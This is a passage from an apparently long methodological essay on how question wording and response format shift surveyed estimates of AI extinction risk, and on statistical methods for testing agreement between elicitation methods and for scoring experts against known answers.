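The employee's argument is weaker for the survey of AI researchers that produced the well-known 5%. According to the *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, which runs the survey, only 10.3% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Most of the others probably had no number in mind before they saw the question.

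AI Impacts nevertheless doubts that "5%" is a clumsy way of writing a much smaller number. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. And if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% mean. AI Impacts adds that the huge format effect has been found only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. Finally, it argues that people who have thought a lot about the subject have had time to come across other rare events and revise their estimates downwards, yet their figures are similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

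The point about whole numbers assumes that people start with a number and then round it. Many may instead start with a phrase such as "very unlikely" and look for a number to match. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. The argument about long reflection is also open to doubt, because people who find a risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it. But the spread of high answers is good evidence that at least some researchers mean what they write, since a respondent who enters 50% is unlikely to be trying to express one in a million.

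### Smaller changes to extinction questions

Even an unchanged question can produce very different medians. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a write-up of a July 2018 survey, describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Two of them put the same wording about extinction within 50 years to different samples of more than 200 people. One median was 1% and the other 0.00001%, a hundred thousand times lower. (The write-up later gives the low figure as 0.0001%, which would make the gap ten thousand.)

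This could happen by chance if respondents fall into two camps. Suppose about half the population would choose 1% or more and the rest one of the tiny options. In samples of 200, the share in either camp has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. One sample could easily have 52% in the upper camp and another 48%, which would move the median from one camp to the other. The mean would barely change. Across Greenberg's studies, the means ranged only from 11% to 18%. A format experiment therefore needs a group that gets the original question again, or the researcher may attribute to the format a jump that would have happened anyway.

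Greenberg's respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. In the 2018 survey, 395 Americans typed a percentage instead. Some were asked whether humans would "go extinct" and others whether humans would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference. The median estimates were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500.

An earlier survey by Randle and Eckersley had no answer option below 1%, and it labelled 1 in 100 "No chance, almost no chance". In that survey, 24% of respondents gave extinction within a century at least a 50% chance, compared with 13% in a 2018 survey where respondents typed their answers. The list of options may have contributed to the difference, but so may the five years between the surveys and the three extra countries in one of them.

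The group behind the AI researcher survey also asked about 570 Americans, in four small rounds, how likely very advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some people typed a number, others moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range of values. Those who clicked a button gave substantially lower answers. Two of the buttons read "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. Across all formats, the median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%.

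The pollsters also showed each person an argument about AI risk and then repeated the question. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. Slider users' answers moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. If the pollsters had used only sliders, they might have mistaken this imprecision for people changing their minds.

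The survey of AI researchers randomly assigned three wordings of its extinction question. One covered "future AI advances" with no date, another covered them "within the next 100 years", and a third covered only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 every median was 5% or 10%. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust, and it does show that the 5% doesn't depend on a single phrase. But respondents gave a percentage in all three versions, so comparing them can't reveal an error caused by using percentages. Similar answers may also mean that respondents ignored the date, since a hundred-year limit should lower the estimate of anyone who expects some of the danger to come later.

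In the 2022 survey, the narrower question about loss of control had a higher median answer (10%) than the question about AI advances in general (5%). Different people answered the two questions, and few people write 6%, 7% or 8%. When the middle of the distribution is near the gap between 5% and 10%, a few respondents can double the median.

### Judging deaths and diseases

Psychologists ran into these problems decades ago with risks that already had good statistics. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein et al., 1978) compared two ways of asking Americans about 41 causes of death. In one, people saw a pair of causes, said which killed more people, and estimated how many times more. In the other, people estimated the yearly number of deaths directly, after learning one true figure as a guide, either that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year or that electrocution killed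 about 1,000.

People who started from the smaller number gave lower estimates for most other causes. But with either starting number, people ranked the causes in much the same order and made much the same main error, overestimating rare causes of death and underestimating common ones.

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, varied the format more. They asked four groups how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, using questions that are mathematically interchangeable, and converted every answer to deaths per 100,000 people afflicted. These are the average answers (geometric means) for four conditions:

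| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack | Cancer | Cancer divided by influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100,000 people afflicted, how many die? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 | 10,889 | 28 |
| This many were afflicted. How many died? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 | 10,475 | 1,700 |
| For each person who dies, how many survive? | 26 | 52 | 131 | 160 | 6 |
| This many died. How many survived? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 | 21,749 | 43 |
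| Actual rate | 1 | 800 | 16,250 | 37,500 | 37,500 |

The groups largely agreed on the order of the diseases. Every group rated influenza the least deadly and diabetes next, although they disagreed about whether cancer or heart attacks came first. The estimates themselves differed between formats by a factor of 85 for influenza and 210 for heart attacks. The ratios between diseases also varied widely, unlike those in the public's extinction estimates. Cancer was 6 times as deadly as influenza in one format and about 1,700 times in another. A researcher who had used only one of these formats could have trusted the ranking, but not the estimate of how many times deadlier one disease was than another.

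The question about survivors per death is nearly the same as asking for "1 in X", and respondents saw no examples of rare events. Compared with the question about 100,000 people, it lowered the estimates by a factor of 9 for diabetes, 15 for influenza, 68 for cancer and 99 for heart attacks. This suggests that the "1 in X" format can lower estimates by one or two orders of magnitude even without examples, but it doesn't explain a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. The examples probably account for some of the rest. The subject may too, because people know patients who recovered from heart attacks but have no such experience of extinction.

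### Fixing the probability or the value

A researcher can fix a date or quantity and ask for the probability, or fix a probability and ask for the date or quantity. The 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* randomly assigned AI researchers to one of these two formats for questions about timing. Half gave the probability of a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

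The most relevant milestone was machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who supplied dates gave this a 50% chance of happening within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. Earlier surveys had found the same tendency. The team didn't know which version of the question was more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

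If we assume for simplicity that the chance is constant from year to year, a milestone with a 50% chance within 34 years has a chance of 1 − 0.5^(17/34), or 29%, within 17. So for the same 17 years, one group's answers imply a 50% chance and the other's imply 29%. That is a serious disagreement for anyone planning around 2040, but it is tiny next to the effects on extinction estimates. It also shows that the way a question is asked can affect experts' answers even in their own field.

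A larger gap in the same survey came from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, though an occupation is arguably a collection of tasks. The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

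For ordinary forecasts, asking people for values at fixed probabilities seems to give steadier results than asking for the probabilities of fixed ranges. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the future price of the dollar in roubles. In the probability format, people spread 100 percentage points over five price ranges. In the quantile format, they gave the prices that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. When people returned for a later survey, the correlation between their earlier and later accuracy scores was 0.58 for the quantile format and 0.26 for the probability format. Scores from the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy for the quantile format and 17% for the probability format.

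Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. The two formats need different accuracy measures, and simulations showed that the measure for price ranges compresses differences between forecasters on some questions. The steadier format also confused some people, who gave prices that fell as the percentages rose, which is impossible. Steady answers can also be biased, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

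A yes-or-no event such as extinction has no quantity to estimate, but a researcher could ask for the year by which its probability reaches 1%, or for the number of deaths from AI that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Respondents would then not have to write a very small probability. They would still need to understand what 1% means, and the choice of 1% could influence their answers.

Whether questions are asked in person or online may matter less. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) compared face-to-face interviews with an interactive online survey among student volunteers at the University of Massachusetts, who forecast everyday quantities such as attendance at basketball games. Cruickshank expected the interviews to produce more accurate and less overconfident answers, but the differences were not significant where the two modes were directly comparable. This is reassuring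 for online panels, although forecasting attendance is much easier than estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why the format changes the answer

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. The examples of electrocution deaths and the newborn president both seem to have worked this way. A percentage question may anchor people without showing any number, because the percentages they meet in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 99. Someone who regards extinction as extremely unlikely but possible would then write 1% or 5%. The same person, having just read that death by lightning has a 1-in-300,000 chance, would find 5%, or 1 in 20, absurdly high.

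Rounding has a different effect and may inflate the median. In the 2018 public survey, 34% of respondents gave extinction within 50 years a probability of 0% and 19% gave it 1%, but only 5% gave anything in between. Some of those who wrote 1% probably treated it as the lowest serious answer available. If a little over half of the 1% group meant something far smaller, the true median would be far below 1%. Respondents' median confidence in their 50-year estimates was 80 out of 100, but as a commenter pointed out, a person can be certain that an event is very unlikely while having little idea what 1% means.

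Some respondents write "50%" to mean "don't know". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, traced the excess of 50s in typed answers to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", and found fewer of them when people saw an explicit scale from 0 to 100. Such answers mainly affect the mean. If one respondent in ten writes 50% for this reason instead of a number near zero, the mean rises by about five percentage points, while the median may not change. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tried to prevent this confusion by telling respondents, before its questions with fixed dates, that 50% meant "equally likely as unlikely" and 0% meant the event would certainly never occur.

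The range of a scale also carries information. A list with six options below 1% suggests that sensible people give estimates that low, while a list that starts at 1% suggests that they don't. Respondents who have no number in mind may choose a position on the list, such as "near the bottom", and give whatever value is there.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is the greater risk. For probabilities below 1%, it describes frequencies as more useful than percentages, but it advises against mixing denominators. A survey could follow this advice by asking respondents for the number of chances in 100 million, though they might then anchor on that figure.

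These explanations predict different results, so experiments could distinguish them. If anchoring is responsible, new examples should shift the answers even when the format stays the same. If rounding is responsible, asking first whether the probability is above or below 1%, then above or below 0.1%, and so on, should help. If the 50s are not real estimates, a "don't know" button should remove many of them.

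### The standing panel's question about scenarios

The format changed the meaning of the answers to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's early question about AI progress. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked members to predict what share of the panel would later say that each description fitted best. The institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and later had to reinterpret them. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out why a predicted share of the panel is not the probability of a scenario.

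A forecaster might see a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of hardly any. In the first case everyone on the panel will choose "rapid", and in the second nobody will. The expected share choosing "rapid" is therefore 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. Both are reasonable answers to the question, but only the expected share equals the forecaster's probability. The revised report says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

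*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that the survey question offered only three scenarios, and its author considers even the slow one extremely optimistic about AI. Members who expected less progress than that had no lower option, and the two faster scenarios may have made the slow one look like the cautious choice. Every member saw the same three scenarios, so answers to the original question can't show whether this happened. The institute has since said it is testing framing effects within the panel and will publish the results, but none seem to have appeared yet.

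## Statistical tests of agreement between two methods

A 750,000-fold gap, like the one in the public survey, needs no statistical test. Tests are useful when two methods give, say, 4% and 2%. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be a real but harmless difference, or a difference big enough to mislead someone. Medicine and psychology have standard tests for such cases, because researchers in those fields often compare two instruments without knowing the true value of what they measure.

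### Correlation is not agreement

Suppose four people answer 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% by method A, and 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1% by method B. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here r is exactly 1, even though each person's two answers differ by a factor of ten.

*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) gives a similar example from medicine. Skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat. The full reading and half the reading correlate perfectly, but a clinic could not use them interchangeably. The paper also compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the correlation was 0.94, yet the two readings for one person could differ by 80 litres a minute, when a typical reading was about 450.

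Correlation also rises when the people in the sample vary more. Among people with readings below 500, r was 0.88, and among the rest it was 0.90, both lower than for the whole group. Estimates of AI risk range from far below one in a million to above 50%. Almost any two methods will correlate strongly across that range, because both will produce low estimates from sceptics and high estimates from people who expect disaster.

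Researchers in this field still use correlation as evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, describes as promising some recent work in which AI models role-playing experts gave risk estimates that correlated highly with those of humans. It adds that nobody has yet shown such estimates to be accurate in absolute terms.

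Rank correlation demands even less. Spearman's version replaces each answer by its place in the order and correlates the places. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σg² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of people and g is the gap between a person's two places. Dividing all of one method's answers by a thousand leaves it unchanged. That can be enough for some purposes. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models could disagree about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard is the most valuable. Someone choosing between safeguards needs only the order, but someone publishing a probability needs the size.

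### Differences in log probability

A better measure starts from the ratio of each person's two answers. For person i,

dᵢ = log₁₀(Aᵢ / Cᵢ),

where A and C are the answers by the two methods. A value of 0 means the answers are the same, 0.3 means that A is twice C, and −1 means that A is a tenth of C. Bland and Altman recommend logarithms when differences grow with the size of the quantity, as they do for probabilities that run from 0.1% to 10%. (For probabilities above about 50%, the logarithm of the odds is a better choice.)

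The mean of these values, d̄, measures the systematic difference between the methods. Their standard deviation,

s = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)),

measures how much individuals vary around that difference. Bland and Altman's limits of agreement are d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of people will fall between them.

Here is a made-up case in which six people answer by both methods:

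| Person | Method A | Method C | A/C | log₁₀(A/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.301 |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | −0.301 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 | −0.301 |

The last column adds up to −0.204, so d̄ = −0.034. Since 10^(−0.034) = 0.92, answers by A are on average 8% lower than answers by C. The standard deviation is 0.321, and the standard error of the mean is 0.321/√6 = 0.131. For six people, the multiplier for a 90% confidence interval is 2.015, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

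−0.034 ± 2.015 × 0.131 = −0.298 to 0.230, which as a ratio is 0.50 to 1.70.

The limits of agreement for individuals are much wider:

−0.034 ± 1.96 × 0.321 = −0.662 to 0.594, or 0.22 to 3.9.

Suppose the researcher had decided beforehand that the methods agree if they differ by less than a factor of three, meaning a ratio between 0.33 and 3. The interval for the mean ratio lies inside this margin, so a publisher could report this panel's geometric mean from either method. But the limits for individuals extend beyond the margin on both sides, so a single expert's number, like Hubinger's, might have come out three or four times higher or lower with the other method.

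The two methods' answers differ by less than a factor of three for each of the six people. The limits are a projection to other people like them, and it is rough because the sample is so small. Bland and Altman put the standard error of each limit at about s√(3/n), here 0.227. The 95% confidence interval for the upper limit runs from 1.03 to 15, so the data don't establish that individual answers disagree by more than the margin either.

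### Testing for equivalence

The usual significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true mean difference were zero. For the six people, t = −0.034/0.131 = −0.26, and p is about 0.8. This high p-value doesn't show that the methods agree, because a small or noisy study gives a high p-value whether they agree or not. If six other people's answers by A averaged ten times their answers by C, with a standard deviation of 1.3, p would be about 0.12, so a tenfold difference would count as "not significant". The 90% interval for the ratio would run from 0.85 to 117.

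This mistake has affected patients. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

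An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the methods differ by at least the margin, and declares agreement only if the data rule this out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the common version, two one-sided tests. If δ is the logarithm of the margin, the researcher calculates

t₁ = (d̄ + δ) / (s/√n) and t₂ = (d̄ − δ) / (s/√n).

The methods agree if t₁ is above the critical value and t₂ is below its negative. For a margin of a factor of three, δ = log₁₀3 = 0.477. For the six people, t₁ = 3.4 and t₂ = −3.9. The critical value is 2.015, so the group figure passes the test.

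This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Both tests must succeed, so the chance of wrongly declaring agreement stays at or below 5%.

With a margin of a factor of three, intervals for the mean ratio would lead to these conclusions:

| 90% interval for the mean ratio A/C | Conclusion |
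|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.7 | The methods agree |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | The methods agree, though A gives slightly higher answers |
| 0.85 to 117 | Inconclusive |
| 4 to 9 | The methods disagree |

The second row is possible because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* illustrates this with two groups whose average mood differs by 0.32 points, when only differences of 0.5 or more matter. The result is inconclusive with 15 people per group, but with 200 per group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant and also narrowly passes the test for falling within the 0.5-point margin. The chapter advises researchers to state the margin whenever they claim equivalence, since "the methods agree" could mean within 20% or within a factor of ten.

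### Agreement in a single coefficient

Many studies condense agreement into one number. The intraclass correlation treats the logarithm of person i's answer by method j as a sum, μ + pᵢ + mⱼ + eᵢⱼ: an overall mean, the person's general level, the method's general level and leftover error. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* distinguishes two versions of the coefficient. If σ² stands for the variance of each part, then

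agreement = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ), and consistency = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ).

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation, like ordinary correlation, ignores differences between the methods' general levels. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that if the consistency version is clearly higher than the agreement version, one method gives systematically higher answers than the other.

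Lin's concordance coefficient measures how far the points lie from the line on which both methods give the same answer:

2σ₁₂ / ((μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two methods' means, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* shows that it equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in level and spread.

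In the six-person example, every coefficient is about 0.9 because the methods hardly differ on average. If method C had always given a tenth of method A's estimate, then r, the rank correlation and the consistency coefficient would all be 1, but the agreement coefficient and Lin's coefficient would both fall to 0.51.

These two measures are better, but they also depend on how much the respondents' answers vary. The logarithms of the six answers by method A have a standard deviation of about 0.7. In a panel where it was 2, the same tenfold difference would give a Lin's coefficient of 2 × 4 / (1 + 4 + 4) = 0.89. Researchers also disagree on what such a value means. *Infrared Imaging of the Brain-Eyelid Thermal Tunnel*, a study of children's temperatures, cites a scale on which anything above 0.8 is excellent, then uses another on which anything below 0.90 is poor, so a tenfold error could be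 rated either way. A publisher should base the decision on the mean ratio and the limits of agreement, which are in units that readers can judge.

### Several risks asked in several ways

If respondents estimate several risks by each method, a researcher can also check whether a method measures belief about a particular risk or just a habit of giving high or low answers. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a table of the correlations among all the measures. In one of its examples, a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected how classmates rate each other more than they reflected courtesy.

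The table below applies the idea to made-up answers about three risks. A is a percentage, and C is a "1 in X" answer converted to a probability. The values in brackets are correlations between repeated answers to the same question.

| | A: AI | A: nuclear | A: pandemic | C: AI | C: nuclear | C: pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI | (0.90) | | | | | |
| A: nuclear | 0.64 | (0.90) | | | | |
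| A: pandemic | 0.68 | 0.66 | (0.90) | | | |
| C: AI | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | (0.80) | | |
| C: nuclear | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.36 | (0.80) | |
| C: pandemic | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.38 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. Answers about the same risk from different methods should correlate substantially, and here they do, at 0.54 to 0.56. Those correlations should exceed the ones between different risks measured by different methods, which are 0.20 to 0.24. They should also exceed the ones between different risks measured by the same method. Those are 0.36 to 0.40 for the "1 in X" answers, which meet this condition, and 0.64 to 0.68 for the percentages, which fail it. The same risks should correlate most strongly whichever method is used, and AI and pandemics are the most strongly correlated pair throughout.

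A person's percentage for AI predicts their percentage for nuclear war better than it predicts their own "1 in X" answer for AI. This is likely because some people habitually write large percentages. General pessimism can't explain it, because a pessimist would give high answers in both formats, which would also raise the correlations across methods.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original approach has no formal tests and doesn't separate measurement error from real differences. Their version corrects for error by using several questions for each item, which AI risk surveys rarely have. A more important limitation for risk estimates is that the table consists of correlations, so it would look the same if every "1 in X" answer were a thousand times smaller. Risk estimates therefore also need a comparison of average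 levels, which Marsh and colleagues note that later researchers added. If the mean ratio A/C is the same for every risk, the methods at least agree about how the risks compare.

### The same people or separate groups

When the same people use both methods, each person serves as their own comparison, and the researcher can calculate limits for individuals. But the first answer may influence the second. Someone who has just written 5% may simply convert it to "1 in 20", which would make the methods seem to agree. Asking the question can also change the belief. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by the organisers of the 2022 tournament, warns that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them once asked to think about the possibility.

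Randomising the order of the methods is a partial remedy. Suppose going second shifts the log answer by k for either method, and the true mean difference between A and C is D. The average difference will be D − k for people who start with A and D + k for those who start with C, so the average of the two is D. If the groups' differences are 0.5 and 0.1, then D is 0.3, a factor of two, and k is −0.2. This fails if the shift depends on which method comes first. For instance, examples of rare events can affect a later percentage answer, but not one already given. Comparing only the first answers from each group is a useful check.

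Time between the two answers also helps. Zhu and colleagues gave their forecasters the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped, and ran three surveys with other questions in between. If a panel discusses its answers, the comparison should use the estimates people give before the discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate alone and give written reasons before they talk.

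Randomly assigning each person to only one method keeps answers to one from influencing answers to the other, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did this with its fixed-date and fixed-probability questions. With separate groups, the standard error of the difference is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the log answers in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. It is usually much larger than when each person answers by both methods, because differences between people no longer cancel. Separate groups also can't provide limits of agreement for individuals.

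Either design benefits from asking some people the same question twice by the same method. As Bland and Altman observe, a method that gives inconsistent results can't agree closely with any other. If repeated answers by method A differed with a standard deviation of 0.3, that inconsistency could account for nearly all of the 0.32 between A and C.

### Answers of zero

A forecast of zero has no logarithm. In the 2022 tournament, 7 of the 163 forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 (4.3%) were exactly 0, and 6 of those 7 came from superforecasters. The forecasters who answered 0 may have thought extinction was impossible or rounded down from a very small probability.

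Leaving out the zeros removes the most sceptical people, and replacing them with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. The geometric mean of the tournament's 156 nonzero forecasts was roughly 0.4%. Replacing each zero with one in a million lowers it to about 0.3%, and using one in a quadrillion lowers it to about 0.1%.

The effect on a test of agreement can be larger. Suppose person 6 in the example had answered 0 by method A instead of 0.1%:

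| Treatment of the zero | 90% interval for the mean ratio | Within a factor of three? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave person 6 out | 0.51 to 2.1 | Yes |
| Replace with 0.01% | 0.20 to 2.0 | No |
| Replace with 0.0001% | 0.02 to 4.0 | No |

The methods pass only if the researcher discards the person on whom they disagree most. Researchers can better prevent this problem by asking anyone who answers zero a follow-up question, such as "Do you mean impossible, or less than one in a million?" If it is too late to ask, the researcher should choose a value to replace the zeros before seeing the data, report the result for at least one other value, and say how many zeros there were. If the conclusion changes with that value, the test is inconclusive.

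### Medians and bootstrap intervals

Medians mostly avoid this difficulty because a zero counts only as an answer below the middle. They also limit the effect of outliers, which is why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses them to combine experts' estimates. Most published AI risk figures are medians, so a publisher will often want to test the median itself.

The ratio of the medians can be above 1 when the median of the ratios is below 1, or the reverse. In the six-person example, the median is 1.5% by A and 1.25% by C, so the ratio of the medians, which compares the published figures, is 1.2. But the median of the six individual ratios, which compare each person's own two answers, is 0.75, so the typical person gave a lower answer by A.

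A bootstrap gives an interval for a median, which the formulas above don't. A computer randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both medians and their ratio, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the ratios form the interval, and the methods agree if it lies inside the margin. If the same people used both methods, the computer draws each person's two answers together. If different people used each method, it draws from each group separately.

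Six people are far too few for this. Respondents could also form two camps, as they may have in Greenberg's surveys. The interval could then stretch from one camp to the other, across several orders of magnitude, even with a large sample.

### Sample size and the choice of margin

For an 80% chance of confirming agreement between two methods that truly agree on average, the approximation that Lakens gives comes to

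n = 8.6s²/δ² people who use both methods, or n = 17.1σ²/δ² in each separate group,

where σ is the standard deviation of the log answers within a group. With a margin of a factor of three and s = 1, about 38 people are enough if they use both methods. Separate groups need about 75 people each if σ = 1 and about 300 each if σ = 2. The numbers rise further if the methods differ slightly. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that aims for a 90% chance, a true difference one-fifth the size of the margin raises the requirement from 88 to 109 people per group.

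Recruiting this many participants is easy with the public but hard with specialists. If the tournament's 32 AI experts had been split into two groups of 16, with σ = 1, the 90% interval would have extended a factor of four either side of the estimate, so the methods would have failed a factor-of-three test even if their averages had been identical. Studies with small expert panels therefore have to use both methods on the same people and accept the risk that one answer influences the other.

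Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular margin use the smallest difference their sample can reliably rule out. This is a poor rule for risk estimates because it gives smaller and noisier studies wider margins. With 100 people per group and σ = 2, the margin would be almost a factor of seven, wide enough to treat 5% and 0.8% as the same.

Bland and Altman base the margin of acceptable disagreement on the decision the measurement informs. A difference of 10 litres a minute between two breathing meters would not change a patient's treatment, but a difference of 100 might. Suppose a regulator will require outside testing of AI systems if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and earlier surveys suggest a figure near 5%. A second method could give an estimate a quarter as high, or any amount higher, without changing what the regulator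 does. The margin can therefore be wide, and it need not be the same in both directions. If the expected figure were 1.5%, even a factor of 1.6 could reverse the decision, and few studies could show agreement that close. If a funder sets a budget in proportion to the risk, there is no threshold, and an estimate three times too high would triple the spending. The margin should then reflect how large a budget error the funder would accept.

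The researcher should write down the margin before collecting the answers, whatever the reason for choosing it. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could often get either a pass or a fail. In the example, the six people's answers pass with a factor of three and, very narrowly, with a factor of two, but fail with a factor of 1.9.

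## Checks against known answers and the rules of probability

Comparing two methods can't reveal an error that both share, so a researcher needs other checks. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, but the researcher can ask the same respondents other questions whose answers are known, and can check whether their answers about catastrophe contradict one another.

### Scoring experts on known answers

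The best-known way to test experts like this is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Before the questions of interest, experts answer perhaps ten to twenty questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For one such question in a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, experts estimated the average blood lead level that a UN report gave for children in Nigeria. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

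If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true answers about one should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above the highest value. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. With N questions, nₖ true answers in band k and pₖ the probability that band should have, the analyst calculates

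T = 2 Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / Npₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question it equals Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the question's plausible range that band k covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

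In this made-up example, three experts answer 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. All three give 50 as their middle value for every question, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Lowest and highest values | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 54% |
| B | 40 and 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 1.15 | 46% |
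| C | 48 and 52 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 | 2.58 | 0 |

C's ranges contain the truth 8 times out of 20 instead of 18. Even without the cut-off, C would get almost no weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes the foodborne disease study, in which only 4 of 72 experts scored above 0.05. Weighting the experts equally still gave acceptable calibration, but the combined ranges were very wide. The average information score was 1.56 for individual experts, about 0.5 for the equally weighted panels, and 1.14 for the performance-weighted panels.

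Judged on both scores together, performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of that study's 112 panels, compared with 97% of 33 earlier studies. Many of the 112 panels shared members, so they are not 112 separate tests. For central estimates, much of the gain seems to come from asking experts for ranges, even without performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts, with a simple combination of the experts' medians as the baseline. Combining whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved on this baseline by 46%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

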